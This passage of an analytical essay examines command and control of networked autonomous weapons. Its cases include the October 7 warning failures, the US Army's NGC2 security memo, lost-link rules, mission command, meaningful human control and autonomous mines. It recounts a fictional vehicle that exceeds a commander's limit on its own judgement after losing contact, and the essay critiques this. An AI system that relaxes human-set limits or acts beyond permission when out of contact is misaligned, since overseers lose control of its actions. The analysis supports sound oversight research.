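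At 2:30 a.m. on October 7, the head of the army's operations division learned of warning signs. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that he sent two drones to look, but one malfunctioned and the other took off too late. The reports he received did not sound urgent, so he arranged meetings for 7:30 and 8:30. The attack began at about 6:30. The army had kept its usual deployment along the border, and the attackers defeated its Gaza Division for about ten hours, according to Middle East Eye.

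Tougher cameras might have given the defenders more time, but they would not have put more soldiers behind the fence. The simultaneous loss of cameras along the border was also a warning. A network could automatically raise an alarm over such a loss, but that would have helped only if a force had been ready to respond within minutes. The people responsible for the intelligence failures had the information but, in the words of an army official quoted by DW, "did not even imagine such a scenario".

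Some of this evidence is weak. A panel that reviewed 25 of the army's own inquiries judged only nine to be thorough and reliable, Ynet reports. The inquiry into how the army had planned to defend the border was among the nine, but the panel considered those into the operations division and the night before the attack unfit to learn from. In October 2026 Israel still had no state commission of inquiry, and Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that critics feared evidence would be lost because of the delay. According to The Yeshiva World's *BORDER CONTROVERSY*, work to rebuild the fence had already begun, and critics doubted that Israel had dealt with the failures.

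### The US Army's security memo

In an internal memo signed on 5 September 2025, the US Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote that the Army should treat the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting, undetected access to it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their security clearance, and the system did not log their actions. The prototype also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

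In the field, one captured tablet might therefore have given an enemy access to the whole system. Without a log, the Army would have struggled to find out what the enemy had read or changed. Chiulli blamed haste as well as software. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes his complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system".

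Anduril, the lead contractor, called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir, its partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform, but this did not address the findings about other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer said its review process had helped the programme office and the supplier put mitigations in place. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told reporters that the company had switched on existing security features in its software that the first prototype did not use. That could explain a quick fix for access and logging, but it would not repair flaws in other companies' code.

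Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) also quotes the Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, who objected to the memo itself and said a conversation would have been enough. A conversation is faster, but a written finding lets an auditor check later whether anyone fixed the problem.

By August 2026, the Army said it was scanning every application's code and assessing its risks before allowing it into the system. In one recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for an intrusion, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Isolation limits the harm a compromised application can do, but a false alarm could take away an application that soldiers need in the middle of a battle.

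These descriptions come from the Army. Its evaluators were more reserved about a test in January and February 2026. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the evaluators found the communications equipment resilient but "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They left a review of the system's vulnerabilities and tests with degraded communications for later events.

A ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert that July exposed more ordinary weaknesses. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that equipment overheated and connections often dropped. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their tablets. The Army still decided to expand the system. Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Army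 was delivering the software to its corps for the Indo-Pacific and hiring nine companies to write more applications for it. The new checks will have to keep up with those applications and their updates.

The problem also predates this prototype. In 2015 the Pentagon's testers warned that weaknesses in WIN-T, an earlier Army network, put the entire defence network at risk because so many systems were connected to it.

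### When the network loses contact with its commander

A network that controls weapons needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. Its designers have to choose that rule before anyone knows why the link will fail. Even when the link does fail, the network may be unable to distinguish jamming from a dead relay or a destroyed headquarters.

The simplest rule for a gun that loses its link to its operator is to stop firing. A gun guarding a camp then cannot fire on a returning patrol when nobody can cancel the shot. But an enemy can also disable the gun by jamming the link, so the rule is safe only if soldiers nearby can take over the defence.

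A network that keeps following its last order after losing contact with its commander is harder to disable. This works well if the commander expected jamming and set limits that will still make sense hours later. But a colonel who has allowed fire on armoured vehicles on the eastern approach cannot withdraw that permission if a ceasefire begins or a friendly company moves into the area. A storm that cuts the radio link may also make half the sensor groups raise a false alarm every minute, and nobody would be able to tell the gun to ignore them.

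A third possibility is to fall back to reporting only. The weapons stop, but the sensors keep running, send warnings to any soldiers within radio range and store their other reports. This keeps much of the network's value at little risk to friendly troops or civilians. But it does nothing to stop an attacker, and if no soldiers are within range, the camp is no better protected than if the whole network had stopped. The stored reports may also fill the channel when the link returns, so the network should send current positions first.

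Any rule for lost contact must define when contact is lost. Suppose headquarters sends a gun a confirmation every ten seconds, and interference gives each one an even chance of arriving. If the gun stops after three missed confirmations in a row, it will first stop after about two minutes and 20 seconds on average, even though about half the confirmations still arrive. If it stops only after ten, the average rises to more than five and a half hours. But the gun could then stay active without supervision for up to 100 seconds after the link fails completely, long enough for a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second to travel 1.5 kilometres.

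For most ground weapons, the best default is to report only, and permission to fire should expire unless the commander renews it. She can set the time limit when she gives the order, perhaps a minute for a gun beside a road that civilians use and several hours for one covering a minefield nobody has reason to enter. A ship's missile defence may need permission that lasts longer, because its targets arrive within seconds and few friendly aircraft fly like missiles. Renewals need digital signatures, or an enemy could renew the permission by imitating headquarters. The gun should also measure the time limit with its own clock, since a false GPS signal could set the time back and extend the permission.

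## Commanding a network and controlling it

A commander can limit what a network may do by itself by giving it permission to fire that expires unless the commander renews it. Armed forces developed other ways to limit delegated control long before they had autonomous weapons, because commanders have always delegated control to people they could not see.

### What a commander keeps when she delegates

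*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine that lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership.

When the colonel let a company commander fire on armoured vehicles on the eastern approach after midnight, she gave him some of her authority and left many decisions to him. But she is still responsible for holding the bridge, and her own superior can ask why she set those limits. She can tighten them or withdraw the permission, as long as her orders reach the company commander.

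The commander also needs to hear what her company commander is doing. *The Nature of Command and Control*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, describes command as the exercise of authority and control as feedback on its effects. If the company commander reports that vehicles are coming along the riverbank instead of the route she expected, she can correct her order. A sensor network can supply such feedback faster than people can. By the same definition, a commander who sends a gun its limits and receives no feedback is commanding it without controlling it.

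The Marine doctrine accepts that only computers are fast and precise enough for some kinds of control, such as guiding a missile in flight. It leaves tactics and strategy to skilled, experienced people. Choosing which vehicle to shoot falls somewhere between the two.

### Mission command

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command. According to the summary in The Lightning Press' *Mission command*, the US Army uses it because no one person ever knows enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with them all. The Marine manual *Command and Control* describes the aim as reducing how much command and control a force needs.

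In military doctrine, disciplined initiative depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired result. Suppose a colonel tells her company commanders to keep a bridge usable until dawn so that the division can cross. At three in the morning, one of them learns that the enemy is wading across a ford upstream. Her order never mentioned a ford, but he sends a platoon there because he knows what the order was for.

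The arrangement relies on the commander trusting her subordinate's judgement and on his trusting her to support a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Most Western armies claim to work this way but vary considerably in how far they actually do so. Even supporters of the approach prefer detailed instructions for some technical tasks.

### Weapons control orders and command by negation

Air-defence crews have less time to interpret a commander's intent, and a mistake may bring down a friendly aircraft. Their commanders therefore use three standard weapons control orders:

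- Weapons free: crews may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

A crew may fire at unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Suppose 100 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft fly past a battery whose equipment recognises 95 percent of the friendly ones and 80 percent of the hostile ones, and marks the rest as unknown. The crew may fire at all ten hostile aircraft and five friendly ones under weapons free, but at only eight hostile aircraft and no friendly ones under weapons tight. A commander who has kept all friendly aircraft out of the area might choose free, while one with airliners overhead would choose tight or hold.

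Software can apply these orders easily, because each is a rule about a label. But a weapons-tight order protects a friendly aircraft only if the label is right. If the software labels an airliner hostile, the order permits the crew to fire at it.

The US Navy uses a looser arrangement called command by negation. In a carrier group, one officer may run the air defence while another hunts submarines. Each acts without asking permission and keeps the group's commander informed, and the commander intervenes only to stop or change what they are doing. This keeps one person from holding up every decision during an attack by many missiles.

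Command by negation resembles having a human on the loop, since silence counts as consent in both. However, silence can also mean that the radio has failed or that the commander never received the report. An experienced officer who has heard nothing for an hour may become more cautious or try another channel. Software will do so only if its designers have specified how long a silence is suspicious and how to respond.

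### Translating one order for a machine

Suppose the colonel assigns the eastern approach to ground sensors connected to a gun. Her order is to stop enemy armour from using the approach between midnight and dawn so that the division can cross the bridge, but the software needs conditions it can check.

| Limit | The colonel's words | The software's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The eastern approach | Every place where the target could be, allowing for errors in its estimated position, is inside a shape drawn on the map |
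| Time | Between midnight and dawn | The gun's own clock reads between 00:00 and 05:40 |
| Target type | Enemy armour | The classifier gives a probability of at least 0.95 that the target is an armoured vehicle, and every friendly vehicle has reported in the last 30 seconds from more than 300 metres away |
| Permitted action | Stop them | Fire up to four rounds, then report and wait |

The gun may fire only when all four conditions are true. Writing the order this way lets engineers test each condition on recorded data. The software can also log what it calculated when the gun fired, and that record is usually more exact than a human subordinate's recollection.

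But the four conditions leave out the purpose of the order. If the bridge collapses at two in the morning, the division can no longer cross. A company commander would call the colonel, but the gun will keep firing at vehicles that meet the conditions. An armoured ambulance can also meet them, as can a tank whose crew is waving a white flag. Engineers could add a sensor on the bridge and software that recognises medical markings, but they can only add checks for situations they have thought of.

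The limits can also stop the gun from firing when the colonel would want it to, for example if a tank halts 20 metres outside the permitted area and starts shelling the bridge.

The translation also adds details that the colonel never mentioned, such as the probability of 0.95, which an engineer may have picked. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, as many as one in 20 of the vehicles that pass this check will not be armoured vehicles. She might accept that on a closed military road but not on one that refugees are using. Unless somebody tells her the number, an engineer who has never seen the road may have made that decision for her.

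### Would better information spread decisions out or pull them upwards?

Supporters of network-centric warfare expected that units with a shared picture would coordinate themselves. *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War* (Smith, 2010) examines the boldest version of this idea, David Alberts and Richard Hayes's argument that command and control does not require a single commander. In their view, information systems would let armed forces delegate important decisions to the people closest to the action, who would "self-synchronise".

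Smith, an Australian army officer, objects that these theorists reduce command to making decisions and controlling their execution, leaving out authority and leadership. Authority matters because whoever holds it is accountable to someone for how they use it. Two companies with the same display might agree on which of them should defend a ford, but if both would rather stay at the bridge, someone has to order one of them to go.

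Others, by contrast, expected better information to tempt distant commanders to direct small units. American joint doctrine, quoted in IDGA's *The Changing Nature of the Facets of Mission Command*, acknowledges that new technology makes it easier for senior leaders "to assert themselves at the tactical level". The passage calls this their prerogative but says subordinates should still decide how to carry out operations.

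The historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in the Marine Corps' *Command and Control Theory*, states that an organisation with too little information for its task must either process more information or redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. Mission command is a way of doing the second.

In *Command in War* (1985), van Creveld traces this problem from ancient armies to Vietnam. At Jena in 1806, Napoleon fought what he believed was the main Prussian army, while one of his corps fought the actual main army about 20 kilometres away at Auerstedt and won without his help. It could do so because each corps had its own infantry, cavalry and artillery and could fight alone for a time. But loose control also meant that another French corps spent the day between the two battles and fought in neither.

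In Vietnam, the United States chose to process more information. Senior officers could fly over a battle in helicopters, sometimes several at once, each supervising the one below. The company commander on the ground then had to fight the enemy while answering questions from overhead. Van Creveld's chapter on the war is titled "The Helicopter and the Computer". His cases show that more information can leave a subordinate with less freedom, but they cannot prove a general law because he selected them and wrote before digital networks.

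According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, the 3rd Infantry Division advanced on Baghdad in 2003 about 24 hours ahead of what its higher headquarters knew and ordered. That figure comes from an interview with the division's commander, who may have wanted to stress his independence. Later in Iraq and Afghanistan, large staffs wrote detailed orders for units as small as platoons and watched what they did. The contrast does not support the prediction that networks push decisions downwards, because the division had the most freedom when its superiors' information was out of date.

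The fighter pilots with Link 16 are evidence for the other side. They coordinated ambushes among themselves, although they had one clear task and a controller to direct them. Technology seems to make both outcomes possible, and superiors determine which one occurs by how they choose to use it.

A network connected to a weapon gives superiors even more opportunity to interfere. A distant general could change the gun's probability threshold without the colonel knowing. If three headquarters can all send orders to the gun, the gun needs a rule for handling conflicts. A sensible rule would let any of them stop the gun but let only the colonel widen its limits, since she is accountable for what it does.

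### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define the term in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

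Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to the theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could respond to reasons. A person with agoraphobia, for example, may recognise a reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a process made up of people and machines together, and arrive at two conditions.

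They call the first condition tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. They borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose a commander does not want to fire when children are near the target. Both of these statements must then be true:

- If children were present, the system would detect them and hold fire.
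- If no children were present, the system would not report any.

A gun that has never hit a child only because no child has come near it has not passed this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A ground sensor's classifier could fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise sand instead of the objects it was meant to detect.

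They also use a military example, in which the British navy's Goalkeeper gun supposedly classified an Argentine Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands War because France, an ally, made Exocets. The history is doubtful, since the Royal Navy adopted Goalkeeper only after that war. The logical point still holds, because recognising a missile's type does not establish who fired it.

Tracing, the second condition, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their moral responsibility for it. That responsibility may come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check it before taking off, although he has to trust engineers for much of what he cannot check.

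Tracing could easily fail for the gun at the eastern approach. The colonel knows the order's purpose and that refugees use the road, while an engineer knows that the classifier was trained on recordings made in a desert. If neither tells the other, nobody understands both the system and the situation. Naming the colonel responsible would not solve this. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that the responsible person also needs suitable training and a system on which they can act.

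Kozlovski notes that the theory deliberately leaves open how much this person has to understand. The colonel needs to know how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank and which conditions make this more likely, but she probably doesn't need to read its code.

The theory also helps explain what her translated order lost. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, which are close to an action, from distal reasons, which lie further behind it. A system can respond perfectly to the first and fail on the second. After the bridge collapses, the gun still responds correctly to the proximal reason for firing at a particular tank, which is that the tank is an enemy's and in the permitted area, but it no longer responds to the distal reason, the one for guarding the approach.

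Even a system that considered every reason might not find one right answer. Suppose a tank stops beside a farmhouse that may have people inside. One reasonable commander might fire to protect the bridge, and another might wait. Kozlovski argues that the theory has paid too little attention to cases where the reasons do not determine one answer. For a weapon, referring such cases to a person is usually safest, but this requires enough time and a working link.

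Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons to come from designers or legislators as well as the operator. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad aims. Their conditions describe who is in control, and people have to judge separately whether the system's actions are right.

### The proposal to replace control with command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. Diplomats negotiating at the United Nations have also moved away from "meaningful human control", towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Kate Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a system of instructions written in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base it on mission command, so the commander states her intent and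 the machine acts on its own within it.

People who favor commanding these networks over controlling them closely argue that close control defeats the purpose of autonomy. If a person must watch a machine constantly and be ready to step in, the machine cannot act faster than that person, and an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. They also point out that armies already assign responsibility through command, so a new arrangement could use existing rules.

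This criticism is strong against control as they define it, in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. It is weaker against the account of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose conditions do not require anyone to watch. A machine that acts alone can meet those conditions if it responds to the right reasons and someone understands it. The two ideas are therefore closer than the change of name suggests.

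Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story. A soldier is unconscious after an attack and needs surgery, but enemy air defences make a helicopter too dangerous. The commander decides to send him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly hidden track under trees.

The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report immediately if its risk of detection rises above set limits. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and decides on its own to slow down to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track, and the detour would add 7 percent.

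The vehicle sends a message, which does not get through, and takes the detour anyway. When the vehicle is partway along, the commander receives the notification and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital alive.

On a 40-minute journey, the 5 percent limit allows two minutes, and the vehicle exceeds it by 48 seconds, reaching 7 percent, to save a life. Few commanders would object. But the vehicle in the story takes more freedom when it loses contact, which is the reverse of the safest rule for most guns. If a gun relaxed its limits on area or target type when it lost its link, an enemy could use a jammer to make it do so. Hepworth and colleagues say that their framework extends to all military systems with AI, so it would need to separate limits that a machine may relax in an emergency, such as a journey time, from limits that it may never relax, such as where it may fire.

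They also use the story to reassess which principles of mission command apply to machines, a question Robert Bunker had considered in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Bunker's assessment | Assessment by Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, if the commander can rely on how the machine works |
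| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six answers change to yes. The paper cites recent progress in AI and its own review of research, but it relies heavily on a story written so that the vehicle would succeed. The story illustrates what the paper means by disciplined initiative in a machine, but it isn't evidence that any existing machine has it. A useful trial would put a real vehicle in front of obstacles its designers had not prepared it for, and compare its choices with those of soldiers given the same orders.

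Both assessments give the same answer on risk acceptance, but that answer is doubtful. The vehicle can estimate a risk, but the commander decides whether to accept it, and the wounded soldier bears it.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Command normally involves a subordinate who understands what the commander wants and can be punished for ignoring it. The company commander who sends a platoon to the ford meets both conditions. He can explain how his choice served the order, and a court martial could have tried him if he had gone to sleep instead.

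Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot understand a mission as a person does. They require only a working model of the mission's goals and limits, which they say a machine can have. The commander can then have confidence in the machine based on its training, testing and certification, without the machine trusting her in return. Before it leaves, the vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to the commander, as a soldier would.

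That last step is weaker evidence of understanding from a machine than from a soldier, because software can repeat an order fluently and still act on something else, as the software that recognised snow did. The paper acknowledges that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that nobody has measured, formalised or defined it for the machine. A commander could learn from tests how often a vehicle completed its missions, but not yet whether it had understood a particular order.

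Soldiers may also believe a machine understands more than it does. In one hypothetical case, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software rewards familiar data. The platoon might take this for loyalty and start treating the vehicle like a military dog. People who believe a machine is loyal may expect it to notice when an order has stopped making sense.

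Hepworth and colleagues reply that people remain accountable throughout, because people decided to build the machine, certify it and send it. They place accountability in the unit as a whole and its established rules, rather than in one operator's ability to step in.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it is less clear how it would divide the responsibility. Under the Marine doctrine, authority and responsibility should match, so a person who is free to decide also answers for the result. A machine can be given that freedom but cannot answer for anything, so its share of the responsibility must go to somebody else. If it goes to the commander, she answers for choices that she did not make and may not have been able to foresee, since, according to the paper, predicting the machine's actions may not always be possible. If it goes to the unit, an investigator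 still has to find out who in the unit should have known better.

Some limits would make this fairer. A commander can reasonably answer for a machine that took a longer road, because she knew it might and could roughly estimate the harm. It is harder to justify holding her responsible for a target the machine chose for reasons nobody had anticipated. The proposal therefore works best for tasks where the worst likely mistake is small, such as carrying supplies, and needs much stricter limits for weapons. Like the tracing condition, it still requires a person who understands the machine and the mission.

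### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy, to speed up adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) says its purpose is to build these systems and provide them across the armed forces. The command would join 11 existing ones, each covering a region or a particular task.

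The command does not exist yet. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its special powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation. The Senate's armed services committee has proposed a similar command with a separate budget but more limited purchasing powers.

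*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of November 30, officials planned to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the president their choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not pass a law, the memo allows the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has.

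The Army is also planning a command of its own for autonomous systems. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the order to create it did not specify its leader or location. An Army spokesman said details of its structure and mission would come later. The Army also wants to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units. That could help with tracing, because the colonel would have someone nearby who knew how the gun's software behaved.

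A single headquarters could settle who buys autonomous systems, trains their operators and sets common technical standards, but not, by itself, who commands the systems in battle. Its approved mission is to bring the armed forces and industry together to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems and to "deliver persistent combat power". As Vincent quotes it, the mission does not include deciding who sets a weapon's limits on area, time and target, or who may change them during an operation.

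If the new command supplied the gun at the eastern approach, its engineers might choose the probability threshold and its instructors might train the crew. The colonel would still take her orders from the headquarters running the campaign, and she would need to know which of the gun's settings she had the authority to change.

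## When a network initiates an action

A network initiates an action when a sensor reading meets a condition in its software. No one has to press a key, and the action then runs unless someone stops it. Once the colonel has set the gun's limits, for example, the network can initiate an action on the eastern approach at three in the morning, when she may be asleep.

### Five acts a network can start

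| Act | Example | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more data | A microphone detects an engine and a nearby camera switches on | Wasted battery power, or a signal that reveals the node |
| Moving a sensor | A drone flies to where the engine was | A lost drone, or an accidental border crossing |
| Raising an alert | A message wakes the duty officer | Lost sleep, and less trust in the next alert |
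| Nominating a target | Software adds a vehicle to a list of proposed targets | An officer may approve an attack on the wrong vehicle |
| Releasing a weapon | A launcher fires | People may die, and nobody can undo it |

Networks commonly do the first three without human approval. For example, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports Palantir's claim that its MetaConstellation software automatically notifies users when incoming data meet conditions the users have set.

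Permission for one of these acts does not carry over to the next, partly because each needs better evidence than the one before. In the earlier example of a thousand nodes, about one alert in eight was true at the highest threshold. That may be enough to wake a guard, who can go and look, but a gun that fired on the same alerts would be firing on false alarms about seven times out of eight.

Raising an alert, nominating a target and releasing a weapon require different knowledge. To raise an alert, software only has to establish that something is there. To nominate a target, it must establish what the thing is and why the force may attack it. Before anyone releases a weapon, someone or something must also check who is nearby and whether the situation has changed since the nomination.

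Each step left to a person gives them a chance to check what the software has already done. In public demonstrations of Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and then orders the strike, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Programmers could combine these three steps into one, but the user would lose two chances to notice a mistake.

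A network can also offer a choice of responses. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) describes a proposed system that would detect intruders by radar and could set off sirens, flash-bang devices or small fragmentation grenades. A commander might let the software sound the sirens automatically but require a soldier's approval to set off the grenades.

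The law leaves most of this division to armed forces. It makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no explicit limit on where AI may enter the process, as Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The US Army's cyber command is working it out task by task. Its commander said in October 2026 that people still checked all of its software agents' work, while his staff monitored the agents' performance to decide which tasks they might later do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

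### Who fires the interceptor?

Suppose microphones around a power station listen for drone engines. A server classifies each sound and calculates where it came from, and a launcher fires an interceptor at any coordinates the server sends. An officer switches the system on at eight in the evening. At two in the morning, the microphones detect the engine of a light aircraft whose pilot is lost. The server labels it an attack drone, and the launcher fires.

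If the launcher had needed approval for each shot, the officer would have initiated the launch by pressing a key after seeing a report about this particular aircraft. The network would still have initiated the alert and nominated the target, and its wrong label might have misled her.

Suppose a launcher fires after 20 seconds unless its operator cancels. The network initiates the launch, and the operator can veto it. She might study the display for 15 seconds and choose to let the countdown run, or she might be asleep. The log would be the same in both cases, so an investigator could not tell whether she had made a decision. If she also had a "continue" button that did not affect the countdown, pressing it would at least record that she was awake and had responded.

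In a third arrangement, the network initiates every shot and nobody monitors it. The officer has allowed the system to fire within five kilometres of the power station between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., when the airspace is closed. She is responsible for these limits, including whether anybody warned pilots about the closure, but she made no decision about the light aircraft.

The officer at the power station started a watch when she switched the system on at eight o'clock. Everything after that would proceed unless someone stopped it, but on most nights no engine comes near and no shot follows. To decide whether a person initiated an attack, it is more useful to ask whether their last decision was about this target than to count the hours between the decision and the shot. An artillery officer who orders fire on a truck initiates the attack even though the shell takes 45 seconds to arrive. The officer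 at the power station could not have had the light aircraft in mind, because it had not taken off when she made her decision six hours earlier.

Some cases fall in between. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered and, at 30 kilometres an hour, could be ten kilometres away. If the drones search the area and attack a tank they find alone, the brigade's decision covers that tank only if it belonged to the original formation, and the software may be unable to check. A person's earlier decision determines less about what is attacked as the delay grows and the description of the target becomes looser.

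Whether a person or the network initiates a shot can depend on when contact fails. If the officer approves a shot and the link then breaks, the interceptor completes an action she initiated. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 was somewhat similar. Operators selected the final targets at Russian airfields, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. If the link breaks before anyone has selected a target, the network initiates any later shot, and nobody can stop it. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, is autonomous, and the drone can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Wartime claims about an enemy's weapon need caution, although V2U's reported ability to work without a radio link would clearly be useful on a heavily jammed battlefield.

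### How parts that are not weapons make an autonomous one

No single part of the power station's system both selects and engages targets. The microphones record sound, the server produces labels and coordinates, as it would for a map, and the launcher fires at the coordinates it receives. Each supplier could truthfully say that its product is not an autonomous weapon. The combined system becomes an autonomous weapon when somebody sends the server's output straight to the launcher, which might take a single change in a configuration file.

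Reviewing each part of a network separately can miss what happens when the parts are connected. Suppose one reviewer accepts a server that is wrong about five of every 100 objects it labels as drones, because an officer will check each label. Another accepts a launcher that hits the coordinates it receives 99 times out of 100. If the two are then connected without the officer, about five of every 100 shots go to something that is not a drone, and nearly all of them hit. Someone has to test the whole process, from detecting a sound to firing, and test it again whenever a connection changes. Just Security raises a related problem with definitions that focus on the individual weapon, because autonomy may come to lie in a mesh of connected platforms.

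In the proposed landmine replacement, sensors would report to a terminal, where a soldier would control the munitions. The National Research Council committee judged that this arrangement complied with the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel mines. The treaty defines such a mine as one designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. If an engineer set the radar to trigger the grenades directly, the same equipment would probably fit that definition.

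### Mines and the self-healing minefield

The simplest automatic weapon is a mine that explodes when a ship touches it. The mine's mechanism initiates the explosion, in response to a condition that its makers chose. The ship takes the last step before the explosion, but its crew do not decide to cause it. The sailors who laid the mine chose the area but may have set no time limit, and the only restriction on targets is that they must hit the mine hard enough.

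CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was more selective. The US Navy anchored these mines in deep water during the Cold War, each with a torpedo in a tube. *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page from the VP-4 Association, a Navy patrol squadron's veterans' group, says the mine could distinguish submarines from ships by their sound and attacked only submerged targets. Sondheimer's *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (1974), a Navy patent for a weapon of this kind, describes a mine that listens until it detects a possible target, then transmits sound to classify it. If the target qualifies, the casing opens and releases a torpedo that homes in by itself.

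A system built to that patent would start collecting more data and release its weapon without human involvement in either action. Even collecting the data carries a risk, because a submarine could hear the transmission. Recognising a submarine also does not establish whose it is. A navy that could not rely on the mine to tell them apart would have to keep its own submarines away, so part of the protection against error lay in the commander's choice of area. The US Navy has since retired CAPTOR, and in May 2025 it listed the successor, Hammerhead, as still in development. Hammerhead will also detect passing submarines and launch a torpedo at them.

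DARPA's self-healing minefield could also initiate movement. According to *Self-healing minefield* (2004), when the anti-tank mines detected that someone had opened a path, each calculated a response, and some fired small rockets to hop into the gap. The programme began in June 2000 and demonstrated 100 mines at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, in April 2003. Tom Altschuler, who had managed the programme, said in *Mobile Minefield* (2003) that the field "acts more like a fluid, and less like a static obstacle".

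That fluidity complicates any limit on area. If a commander approves a field 1,000 metres long and 200 wide, and a faulty mine can hop 100 metres in the wrong direction, the area in which someone might meet a mine more than doubles, from 0.2 to about 0.47 square kilometres. The mines calculated their positions relative to one another without GPS, and a map of those positions cannot by itself show where the nearest village is. The demonstration proved that the network could repair itself, but not that it could stay inside a commander's boundary.

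### Phalanx and the automatic modes of Aegis

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. A setting determines whether the gun or a person initiates fire. In automatic mode, the gun searches for approaching objects, identifies threats by their speed and course, and opens fire without waiting for an order, though the crew can tell it to hold fire. In manual mode, it prepares the shot and a person fires.

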